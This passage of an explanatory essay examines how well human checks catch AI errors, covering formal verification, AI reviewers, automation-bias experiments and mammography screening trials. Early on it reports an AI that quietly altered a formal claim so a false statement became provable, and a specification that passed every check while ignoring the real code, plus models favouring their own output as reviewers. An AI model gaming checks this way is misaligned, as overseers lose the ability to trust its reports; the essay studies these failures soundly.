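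*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody has to read them, which would take a person almost six years without a break at a line a second.

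People still have to judge whether the proofs establish the right thing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that certain test programs finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing a built-in check. They cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a simplified model of one kind of computer. This specification was fairly easy to write because almost everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash, and the tests already existed. It doesn't guarantee that the libraries give the right answers. For example, a library that turned every image upside down could pass unless a test ruled that out.

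Specifications of correct behavior are harder to write, and AI often gets them wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI system that had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system quietly added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal version had no counterexamples, and a proof checker would have accepted a proof of it.

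Tolmach and Klaus describe another test, in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the general method from a published paper. Its specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for matching the real program. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in concluding that experts are still necessary, but their examples are convincing.

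People who have tried formal verification with AI also find that the work moves to the specification. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify a protocol, and the proofs needed little human involvement. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the "trusted base", the part that people have to get right themselves, was harder. Reviewers compared the meaning of each formal statement with that of its English version. The exercise also exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics.

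Specification is a necessary step, so doing it carefully becomes more valuable as machines get better at everything else. It can also cover a lot of output. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, a person defines a general recipe for specifications once, and AI can then complete any number of verified tasks without more human work.

Writing one specification for many programs can greatly increase the loss per mistake. Suppose 1,000 programs all contain the same kind of fault, and a person has an 80 percent chance of thinking of it. Someone who reviews the programs separately, with a fresh chance each time, misses about 200 faults. Someone who writes one specification for all of them has a 20 percent chance of missing all 1,000 and otherwise misses none. The expected number of missed faults is 200 either way, but the second person can spend a thousand times as long on that one judgment, which should make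 missing the fault much less likely.

The approach works only as far as someone can specify precisely what they want. A law office can have software check that every case cited in a brief exists, but it can't specify what makes an argument the best one, so a lawyer still has to judge that directly.

### AI that checks AI

Where no proof is possible, the office could have a second AI system review the first one's drafts, as some software teams do with code. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the faulty drafts, their share falls from 10 percent to 2 percent before the lawyer sees them, so the lawyer's reading is worth a fifth as much.

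This assumes that the reviewer can see the faults, which Catalini and colleagues doubt when two systems share blind spots. Suppose half the faults are invisible to both systems. The reviewer catches 80 percent of the other half, so 6 percent of drafts are still faulty. The lawyer's reading is then worth three times as much as the office believes, and stopping it because of the 2 percent figure would be a serious mistake.

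In Epoch AI's tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Choosing between two pieces of work is different from looking for faults in one, but a reviewer with this preference may well approve a draft because it resembles what the reviewer would have written. A model from another developer might not favor the draft, but it could still have some of the same blind spots.

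AI reviewers can still be useful. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges caught three-quarters of the failures in AI-written specifications, nearly as many as the lawyer in the invented office. Whether a person should also read the work depends on which failures the AI judges missed. A human reading would add little if they were subtle ones that people would miss too, but it could catch most of them if they were obvious to anyone who knew what the program was for.

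## Do people catch the machine's errors?

The hypothetical lawyer catches 80 percent of the software's faulty drafts. A final check stops most faults if real people do about that well, but if they catch only 30 percent, most faults reach the client, however much is at stake. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny *automation bias*, and researchers have run many experiments on how people handle advice from AI. These experiments count mistakes without measuring how much harm they would do, so they are evidence about how many errors get past the person checking.

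### Does a person improve on the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

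The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
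| The better of the two, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI made people better at their tasks, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The last two rows matter most for a human check, because they show that people improved on the AI's results when it was worse than they were and made them worse when it was better.

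In one experiment, people worked with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. When identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

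These scores don't directly give the detection rate, because people can also reject the AI's right answers. With the birds, the AI alone would have made 27 mistakes in 100 and the pair made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27, or 63 percent. With the hotel reviews, almost any detection rate is possible. People might have caught none of the AI's 27 mistakes and rejected 4 of its right answers, or caught 14 and rejected 18.

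The earlier formula for a backstop assumed that the lawyer never spoils a good draft. Suppose instead that the lawyer spoils a share w of them. If m is again the probability that the machine gets a draft right and d is the detection rate, the check improves the output only if

(1 − m) · d > m · w

As a machine improves, the person checking it has to spoil a smaller share of its good work for the check to remain worth having. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the lawyer catches 80 percent of them, the lawyer repairs 80 drafts, and the check is worth having as long as the lawyer spoils fewer than 80 of the 900 good ones. If better software produces only 10 faulty drafts, the lawyer repairs 8, and spoiling 9 of the 990 good ones makes the check harmful.

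This problem is probably less serious in a law office than in the experiments. Someone who wrongly rejects the verdict "fake" on a hotel review has to answer "genuine", which is a mistake, but a lawyer who wrongly suspects a citation can look it up, find that it is fine, and lose only some time. The pooled scores also usually give all mistakes equal weight, so a check that prevented one disaster and added three trivial errors would count as a failure.

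The experiments are also too old to include the language models that people use now. About 85 percent of the results come from choices among fixed options, which are unlike reading a long draft. Results varied so much across experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance between people and AI, an arrangement many offices would use.

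Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 papers behind the pooled results and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with that feedback. The average effect (g) of the human–AI team, relative to the better of the human or AI alone, was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 without feedback. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is tentative.

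The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense if people need experience to learn which explanations to distrust. However, none of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result. If feedback does matter, a law office is a difficult place to learn, because someone may discover an invented citation within weeks, but a lawyer may never find out whether a different argument would have won.

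### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The 2014 meta-analysis of automation compared machines that did more of the work with machines that did less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asks whether people also try less hard when the machine is more accurate.

In the paper's model, a recruiter decides whether a job candidate is good enough. Reading the application carefully always gives the right answer but takes effort, so the recruiter does it only when the AI leaves enough doubt. Suppose reading is worth the effort only if following the AI would carry at least a 10 percent chance of a mistake. The recruiter then reads the application if the AI puts the candidate's chance of being good enough between 10 and 90 percent, and otherwise follows the AI. If the AI is useless, the recruiter reads every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is somewhat better, the recruiter skips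 some applications and misses the AI's mistakes on them. A perfect AI makes no mistakes to miss, so the recruiter's decisions are least accurate when the AI is somewhere between useless and perfect.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each and pick out the candidates with strong math skills. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's math, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters were randomly assigned either no AI or one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or practically always. They knew how accurate their AI was, practiced with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The results below cover the final 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

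| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| How often they followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application than those with the better AI or no AI. They were also one percentage point more accurate than recruiters with the better AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was borderline statistically significant on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time when the AI is better, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse as a result.

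The averages also imply rough detection rates, which the paper doesn't report. In every 100 applications, the better AI gave about 15 wrong recommendations, and recruiters overruled about 8 of them, along with 18 of the 85 right ones. The weaker AI gave about 25 wrong recommendations, and recruiters overruled about 24 of them, along with 23 of the 75 right ones. Recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time on their own, so catching 24 of 25 errors seems too good, and the exact numbers may be off. If they are roughly right, recruiters caught a much smaller share of the better AI's errors. They may have paid less attention, or the better AI's remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

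Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same table that the recruiters interfered too much. They would have been right 85 percent of the time, rather than 74 percent, if they had simply followed the better AI. Even recruiters who were told their AI was right more than 99 percent of the time overruled it in 15 percent of cases. For a pure prediction task like this one, Collins would remove the recruiters altogether.

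Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as percentages. The better one had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". This wording could have affected how hard recruiters worked. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the difference in time, but not the difference in accuracy.

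### Programmers who were sure of their code

A recruiter's decision has two possible answers, but code can go wrong in many ways, and the person checking it has to think of the one that occurred. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the automatic tests and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

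Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so a manager couldn't find the bad code by asking reviewers how sure they were.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the required tests, but often their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

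Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in finding and fixing defects in code. In 40 cases people examined a risk that the task's requirements raised, and in 35 they produced evidence of the defect. They understood the evidence in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed the other two defects in other ways. Most failures happened early, when people didn't think of the right thing to test, but in five cases they had the evidence and didn't understand it. Similarly, a lawyer can look up every case in a brief and still not notice that one of them supports the other side.

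The detection rate also depended heavily on the fault. Participants fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest. Skill helped too. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so an office can't assume that someone who uses AI every day is good at checking it.

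Professionals working on code that matters to them might do better than these participants, one of whom admitted checking less because the tasks felt low-stakes. But the agent was wrong in four of the six tasks, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than most users do. If people miss more faults when faults are rare, as the research on monitoring suggests, 39 percent could overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary work.

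### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation bias* can affect trained professionals even when they are free to ignore the machine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

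Physicians who received error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.1 percent for those whose suggestions included errors. Their average scores on a broader measure of reasoning quality were 84.9 and 73.3 percent.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half the cases in the second group had correct suggestions. If the two groups did equally well on cases with correct suggestions, the second group was right only about 62 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. That figure isn't quite a detection rate, because about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and some of those who avoided an error may never have seen it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

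*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that an AI made by itself. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After every answer, the physician saw the AI's answer and its cited sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the AI alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, so here too physicians with the AI did better than physicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

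By the same counts, the AI gave a wrong answer in 92 cases, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of them. That is a detection rate of 34 percent, far below the invented lawyer's 80 percent. In 44 of the other 61 cases, the physician had been wrong from the start, so most of the failures came from a lack of the knowledge needed to correct the AI. In the remaining 17, the physician gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

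Citations seemed to influence whether physicians accepted the AI's wrong answers. When physicians who had started with the right answer thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so plausible wrong answers may have made both the sources and the advice more convincing. The result is still worrying for anyone who checks legal briefs, because looking up a case protects against citations that don't exist, but a real case that only appears to support the argument may make a reader less critical.

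### What raises the detection rate, and what it costs

People catch more errors when they have a reason to look for them and get feedback on their answers. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong, and an AI assistant that sometimes confidently recommended that answer. In their first experiment, people without the assistant solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with it solved 71 percent when it was right and 32 percent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 percent of the time.

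In a later experiment with 450 people recruited online, Shaw and Nave paid some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible for the improvement.

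Feedback may also have helped the programmers. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their solutions had done. The programmers fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 percent in the last three. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks led them to recognize the defect. Because everyone received the feedback, the improvement may have come from practice instead.

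An obvious failure can also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This fits the idea that people relax as soon as the machine is right again, though the size of the drop is very uncertain because only six people were in the second situation.

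Another approach is to make people form their own judgment before they see the machine's, so that they have something to compare it with. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which similar steps that slow users down changed how much they relied on AI. But the dermatology physicians all answered before they saw the AI's answer, and they still gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the AI wasn't. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and others in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Doctors diagnosed better with both arrangements than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly do better with the AI than the AI did alone. Neither study shows how many more of the AI's errors people catch if they have to answer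 first.

Requiring an independent answer also gives up much of the time that automation saves. A lawyer who must choose an argument before seeing the software's choice has to study the case first and then read the software's draft as well. This may be reasonable for a ten-minute decision that could lose the case, but not for every page of a brief.

Careful checking takes time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although the longer figure includes the time to repair the code. Time limits can lead people to catch fewer errors. When Shaw and Nave allowed only 30 seconds per puzzle, people who often used the assistant solved 12 percent of the puzzles on which it was wrong, compared with 20 percent with no time limit.

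The detection rate rose by 24 percentage points between the first three tasks and the last three. Suppose that spending five more minutes on every programming task would produce the same increase. Each additional defect caught would then take about three and a half hours of checking if one task in ten had a silent defect, and about 35 hours if one in a hundred did. That much checking could be worthwhile for software that moves customers' money but a waste for a program that formats a weekly report. The office would waste less of that time if it could tell in advance which outputs are most likely to be wrong.

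## Should people check every case or only some? Evidence from medical imaging

AI systems can often estimate the probability that each answer is correct, which gives an office a rough idea of where the mistakes are. The law office has so far divided the work by step, with the software drafting every filing and the lawyer reading every draft. It could instead divide the work by case, sending out the drafts with a high probability of being correct and giving the lawyer only the others.

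Suppose the software is confident about 800 of its 1,000 drafts, which contain 2 serious faults, and unsure about the other 200, which contain 98. A lawyer who reads only those 200 and still catches 80 percent of their faults misses about 20. Together with the 2 in the unread drafts, that makes about 22 bad filings, compared with 20 if the lawyer read all 1,000 drafts and caught faults at the same rate. The lawyer does a fifth of the reading.

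Care is now worth more for each draft the lawyer reads, because almost half of those drafts are faulty. Catching one more of every hundred faults saves an average of $245 per draft read, compared with $50 when the lawyer read everything. The loss per mistake stays at $50,000, unless the drafts that are hard for the software also tend to come from bigger cases. The number of mistakes that get through depends on whether the lawyer can still catch 80 percent of the faults. Drafts that are hard for software may be hard for people too, and if the lawyer caught only 60 percent, about 41 bad filings would go out. But with almost half the drafts faulty, the lawyer is unlikely to become complacent, and has five times as long to read each one.

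All this assumes that the software's confidence ratings are reliable. If 20 of the faults were in the high-confidence pile, all 20 would reach clients, however carefully the lawyer read the rest.

Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence on whether people should check every case or only some, because AI can score every image and researchers can compare the resulting decisions with expert opinion or a biopsy. Most of this evidence is about escaped errors.

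### Radiologists who gained nothing from a good AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some of them read the same X-rays with and without AI, and in one version of the experiment these readings were at least two weeks apart. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system that was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

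By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists' probability estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's predictions when they could see them. But on average the estimates came no closer to the specialists' opinion, and the radiologists took about 4 percent longer. The clinical history did make them slightly more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

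Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure themselves, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong, and who had been right more often than not.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading:

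log odds of final estimate = b · log(strength of AI evidence) + d · log odds of own estimate

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. Someone who combined this evidence perfectly with their own estimate would give each a weight of 1. The estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI evidence (b) and 0.88 for the radiologist's own estimate (d). For example, a radiologist might think a patient has a 10 percent chance of having a condition, then see an AI prediction that is three times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If that evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, the estimate should rise to 25 percent. With the estimated weights, it rises to only 16 percent.

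Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of it but doesn't by itself make decisions worse, since the estimate still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake, which was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, though both were often based on the same shadow in the same image. A radiologist who has already considered a faint shadow and settled on 10 percent learns little from an AI that reports 35 percent because of that shadow, but may raise the estimate anyway. In 22.5 percent of readings, treating the prediction as independent evidence pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction. Radiologists could therefore give the AI too little weight overall and still give it too much when its prediction added nothing new.

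Agarwal and colleagues then used the data to calculate who should decide each case: the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They assumed each human reading cost $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely expensive, radiologists should decide about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

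Having a radiologist and the AI work together is rarely the best choice because radiologists with AI did worse than the AI alone when it was confident that the condition was absent, and worse than unassisted radiologists when it was unsure. Using the AI didn't save time either. If radiologists combined the information perfectly, the calculation would assign many more cases to the radiologist and the AI together, so training that corrected these mistakes could weaken the argument for having them work separately.

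Nobody has tried this division of labor on real patients. Radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time. An X-ray can show several, so a hospital can skip the radiologist's reading only if the AI can settle every condition that matters.

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) attribute the radiologists' results to CheXpert's design. In their view, the tool was built to replace a radiologist's reading, so a doctor who disagreed with it could only choose between its reading and their own. They write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, although the experiment found no change on average. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare CheXpert with a tool designed for collaboration.

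### Deciding which cases people should get

Two members of the same team later tested a way of dividing the work, using fact-checking instead of X-rays. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), about 1,500 people recruited online judged whether statements were true after seeing how likely the AI model GPT-4o rated each one to be true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for instance, 90 percent of the statements rated at 90 percent were true.

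People were right more often than the AI when its probability for a statement was between about 33 and 69 percent, so the best policy was to have people judge those statements and automate the rest. On a statement rated at 50 percent, following the AI is right half the time, but people were right 62 percent of the time. On a statement rated at 90 percent, following the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and people did worse because they sometimes overruled it.

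The researchers then tried several policies on new participants. The figure for AI alone comes from the AI's own record.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between the AI and people worked better than having either decide all of them. Once the AI had decided the statements on which it had high confidence, showing people its probability for the others made almost no difference.

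People without AI were right on about 64 percent of the uncertain statements, compared with 69 percent of all statements. A manager who looked only at their error rate might think they had become careless, when in fact they had been given harder work.

People in the first stage spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it rated the statement 50 percent likely to be true. This had only a small effect on the quality of their judgment. Overconfidence hurt it more, and 29 percent of the statements people called definitely false were true. The radiologists, by contrast, did not overrate their own reading but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse.

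They also calculated what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone is right 86.4 percent of the time. The best policy gives people 13.9 percent of statements, down from 45.5 percent, and their contribution to overall accuracy falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People then add about three correct answers for every hundred statements they decide, instead of five. If people saw Sol's probabilities and decided every statement, accuracy would fall to 83.0 percent.

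Care still matters just as much on each statement a person decides, because nobody else determines the answer, but it can add less to overall accuracy when people decide fewer statements. If people became one percentage point more accurate on the statements they decide, overall accuracy would rise by 0.14 points with Sol, compared with 0.46 with GPT-4o.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Evidence from breast screening is more encouraging about people working with AI. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support.

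The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were told to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

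*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

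| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers are the closest measure here of missed cancers, although some grow too late to have been visible on the scan. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, as it was designed to do, but didn't establish a reduction.

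Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 with AI and 93 without. Chance may explain part of the gap. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, though finding them earlier could still make treatment easier. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, though none of that increase was in the lowest grade. The share of cancers found at screening, shown in the last row of the table, would rise even if the extra cancers were harmless, so the interval rate is a better measure of the cancers that screening missed.

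In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, cancer was much more common among those with high AI risk scores. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with a score of 10, one for every 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one for every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. If a radiologist's detection rate fell by the same amount in each group, the radiologist would miss about 360 times as many additional cancers per scan in the top group as in the bottom one.

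Radiologists also prevented many false alarms. In that analysis, the AI placed 490 women in its highest-risk category, and radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added 301 women to the 861 recalled in total. Any cancers the radiologists wrongly dismissed could have appeared later as interval cancers, but the trial found no sign that interval cancers increased.

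### Why one worked and the other did not

The studies' results differ partly because they set different standards. MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it, so it could succeed even if the radiologists used the AI imperfectly. Because no group had AI decide alone, the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The chest X-ray experiment set that harder test.

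Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did make that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 104 percent as many. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it. The AI therefore couldn't influence the radiologists' first judgments.

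The choice of comparison doesn't explain everything, because radiologists reading alone have also benefited from AI in breast screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study in which they found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without, and did not recall significantly more women. A difference in the quality of the AI doesn't obviously explain the results either. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one mammography system slightly improved radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory study, having earlier outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists on its own. CheXpert beat 78 percent of the radiologists in its experiment. The tests were different, so we can't use these figures to rank the systems, but CheXpert was clearly good enough to have helped.

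The task probably matters more. A screening radiologist mainly has to decide whether to recall a woman who usually has no symptoms, so the image contains most of the relevant information. A chest radiologist considers several conditions, and the patient's history can change what a shadow means. That makes it harder to decide how much weight to give an AI that has seen only the image.

The form of the advice may also matter. MASAI's radiologists could look again at a marked spot they had overlooked, whereas a 35 percent chance of airspace opacity gives a radiologist nothing specific to check. MASAI's radiologists also used the system for many months, and follow-up tests showed them which of the women they recalled had cancer. The chest radiologists studied 50 examples of the AI's output, then took part in at most a few sessions. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found was 20 percent among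 the first 80,000 women and 29 percent in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the AI and come to trust it more.

Finally, MASAI used the scores to decide how much human attention each scan got. This resembles the policy that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, because the trial assigned the second reader to the scans with the most doubt. Radiologists found no cancer in 13 out of 14 women who received a score of 10, whereas low scores were a much more reliable sign that a woman didn't have cancer. Lång and colleagues also showed radiologists the scores, hoping to make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Since MASAI introduced the scores, the marks and the new routing together, it can't show how much each contributed.

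### Scans that nobody reads

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI. The next step would be to leave the low-risk scans to the AI, and the early analysis gives a reason to consider this. In the AI-supported group, 76 percent of women had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only 6 of the group's 244 cancers among them. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, radiologists would spend about 100 hours reading these scans for each cancer found.

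However, those six are only the cancers that a radiologist noticed. Some women with low scores may have had cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, perhaps because the low score made the radiologist less careful. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that only about 45 percent of interval cancers had received the top score at the earlier screening. A newer version of the AI gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1 percent, but was no better at picking out the interval cancers. Many of those may have been invisible at the earlier screening, so the study doesn't show that a person would have caught them. It does show that better performance on the cancers radiologists already find doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed cancers.

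Radiologists also respond to information that the AI doesn't receive. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A clinic that stopped reading low-risk scans would need another way to identify these women.

Neither study tested what happens when no person reads the scans. Researchers calculated the results of the chest X-ray policy, and in ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the same scans that researchers used to estimate how AI alone would have done. A clinic could have a person read a random sample of the low-risk scans, but with one detectable cancer in every 5,000, a 5 percent sample of 30,000 scans would contain 0.3 cancers on average. The sample would probably not reveal it if the AI began missing twice as many cancers. The clinic would have to wait for the interval cancers, which can take up to two years to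 appear.

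## How errors spread through a sequence of AI steps

An AI system that scores a mammogram makes one judgment about one image, but an agent that prepares a court filing may take a hundred steps, searching for documents, reading them and drafting. Most steps use the results of earlier ones, so an early error can grow much larger before the lawyer sees the draft, or the agent can correct it along the way. How often errors grow or get corrected affects how many reach the lawyer and how hard they are to spot, so this section mainly concerns escaped errors.

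The simplest model multiplies reliabilities, as Kremer's does. If a task has N necessary steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before, then

probability that every step is right = pᴺ

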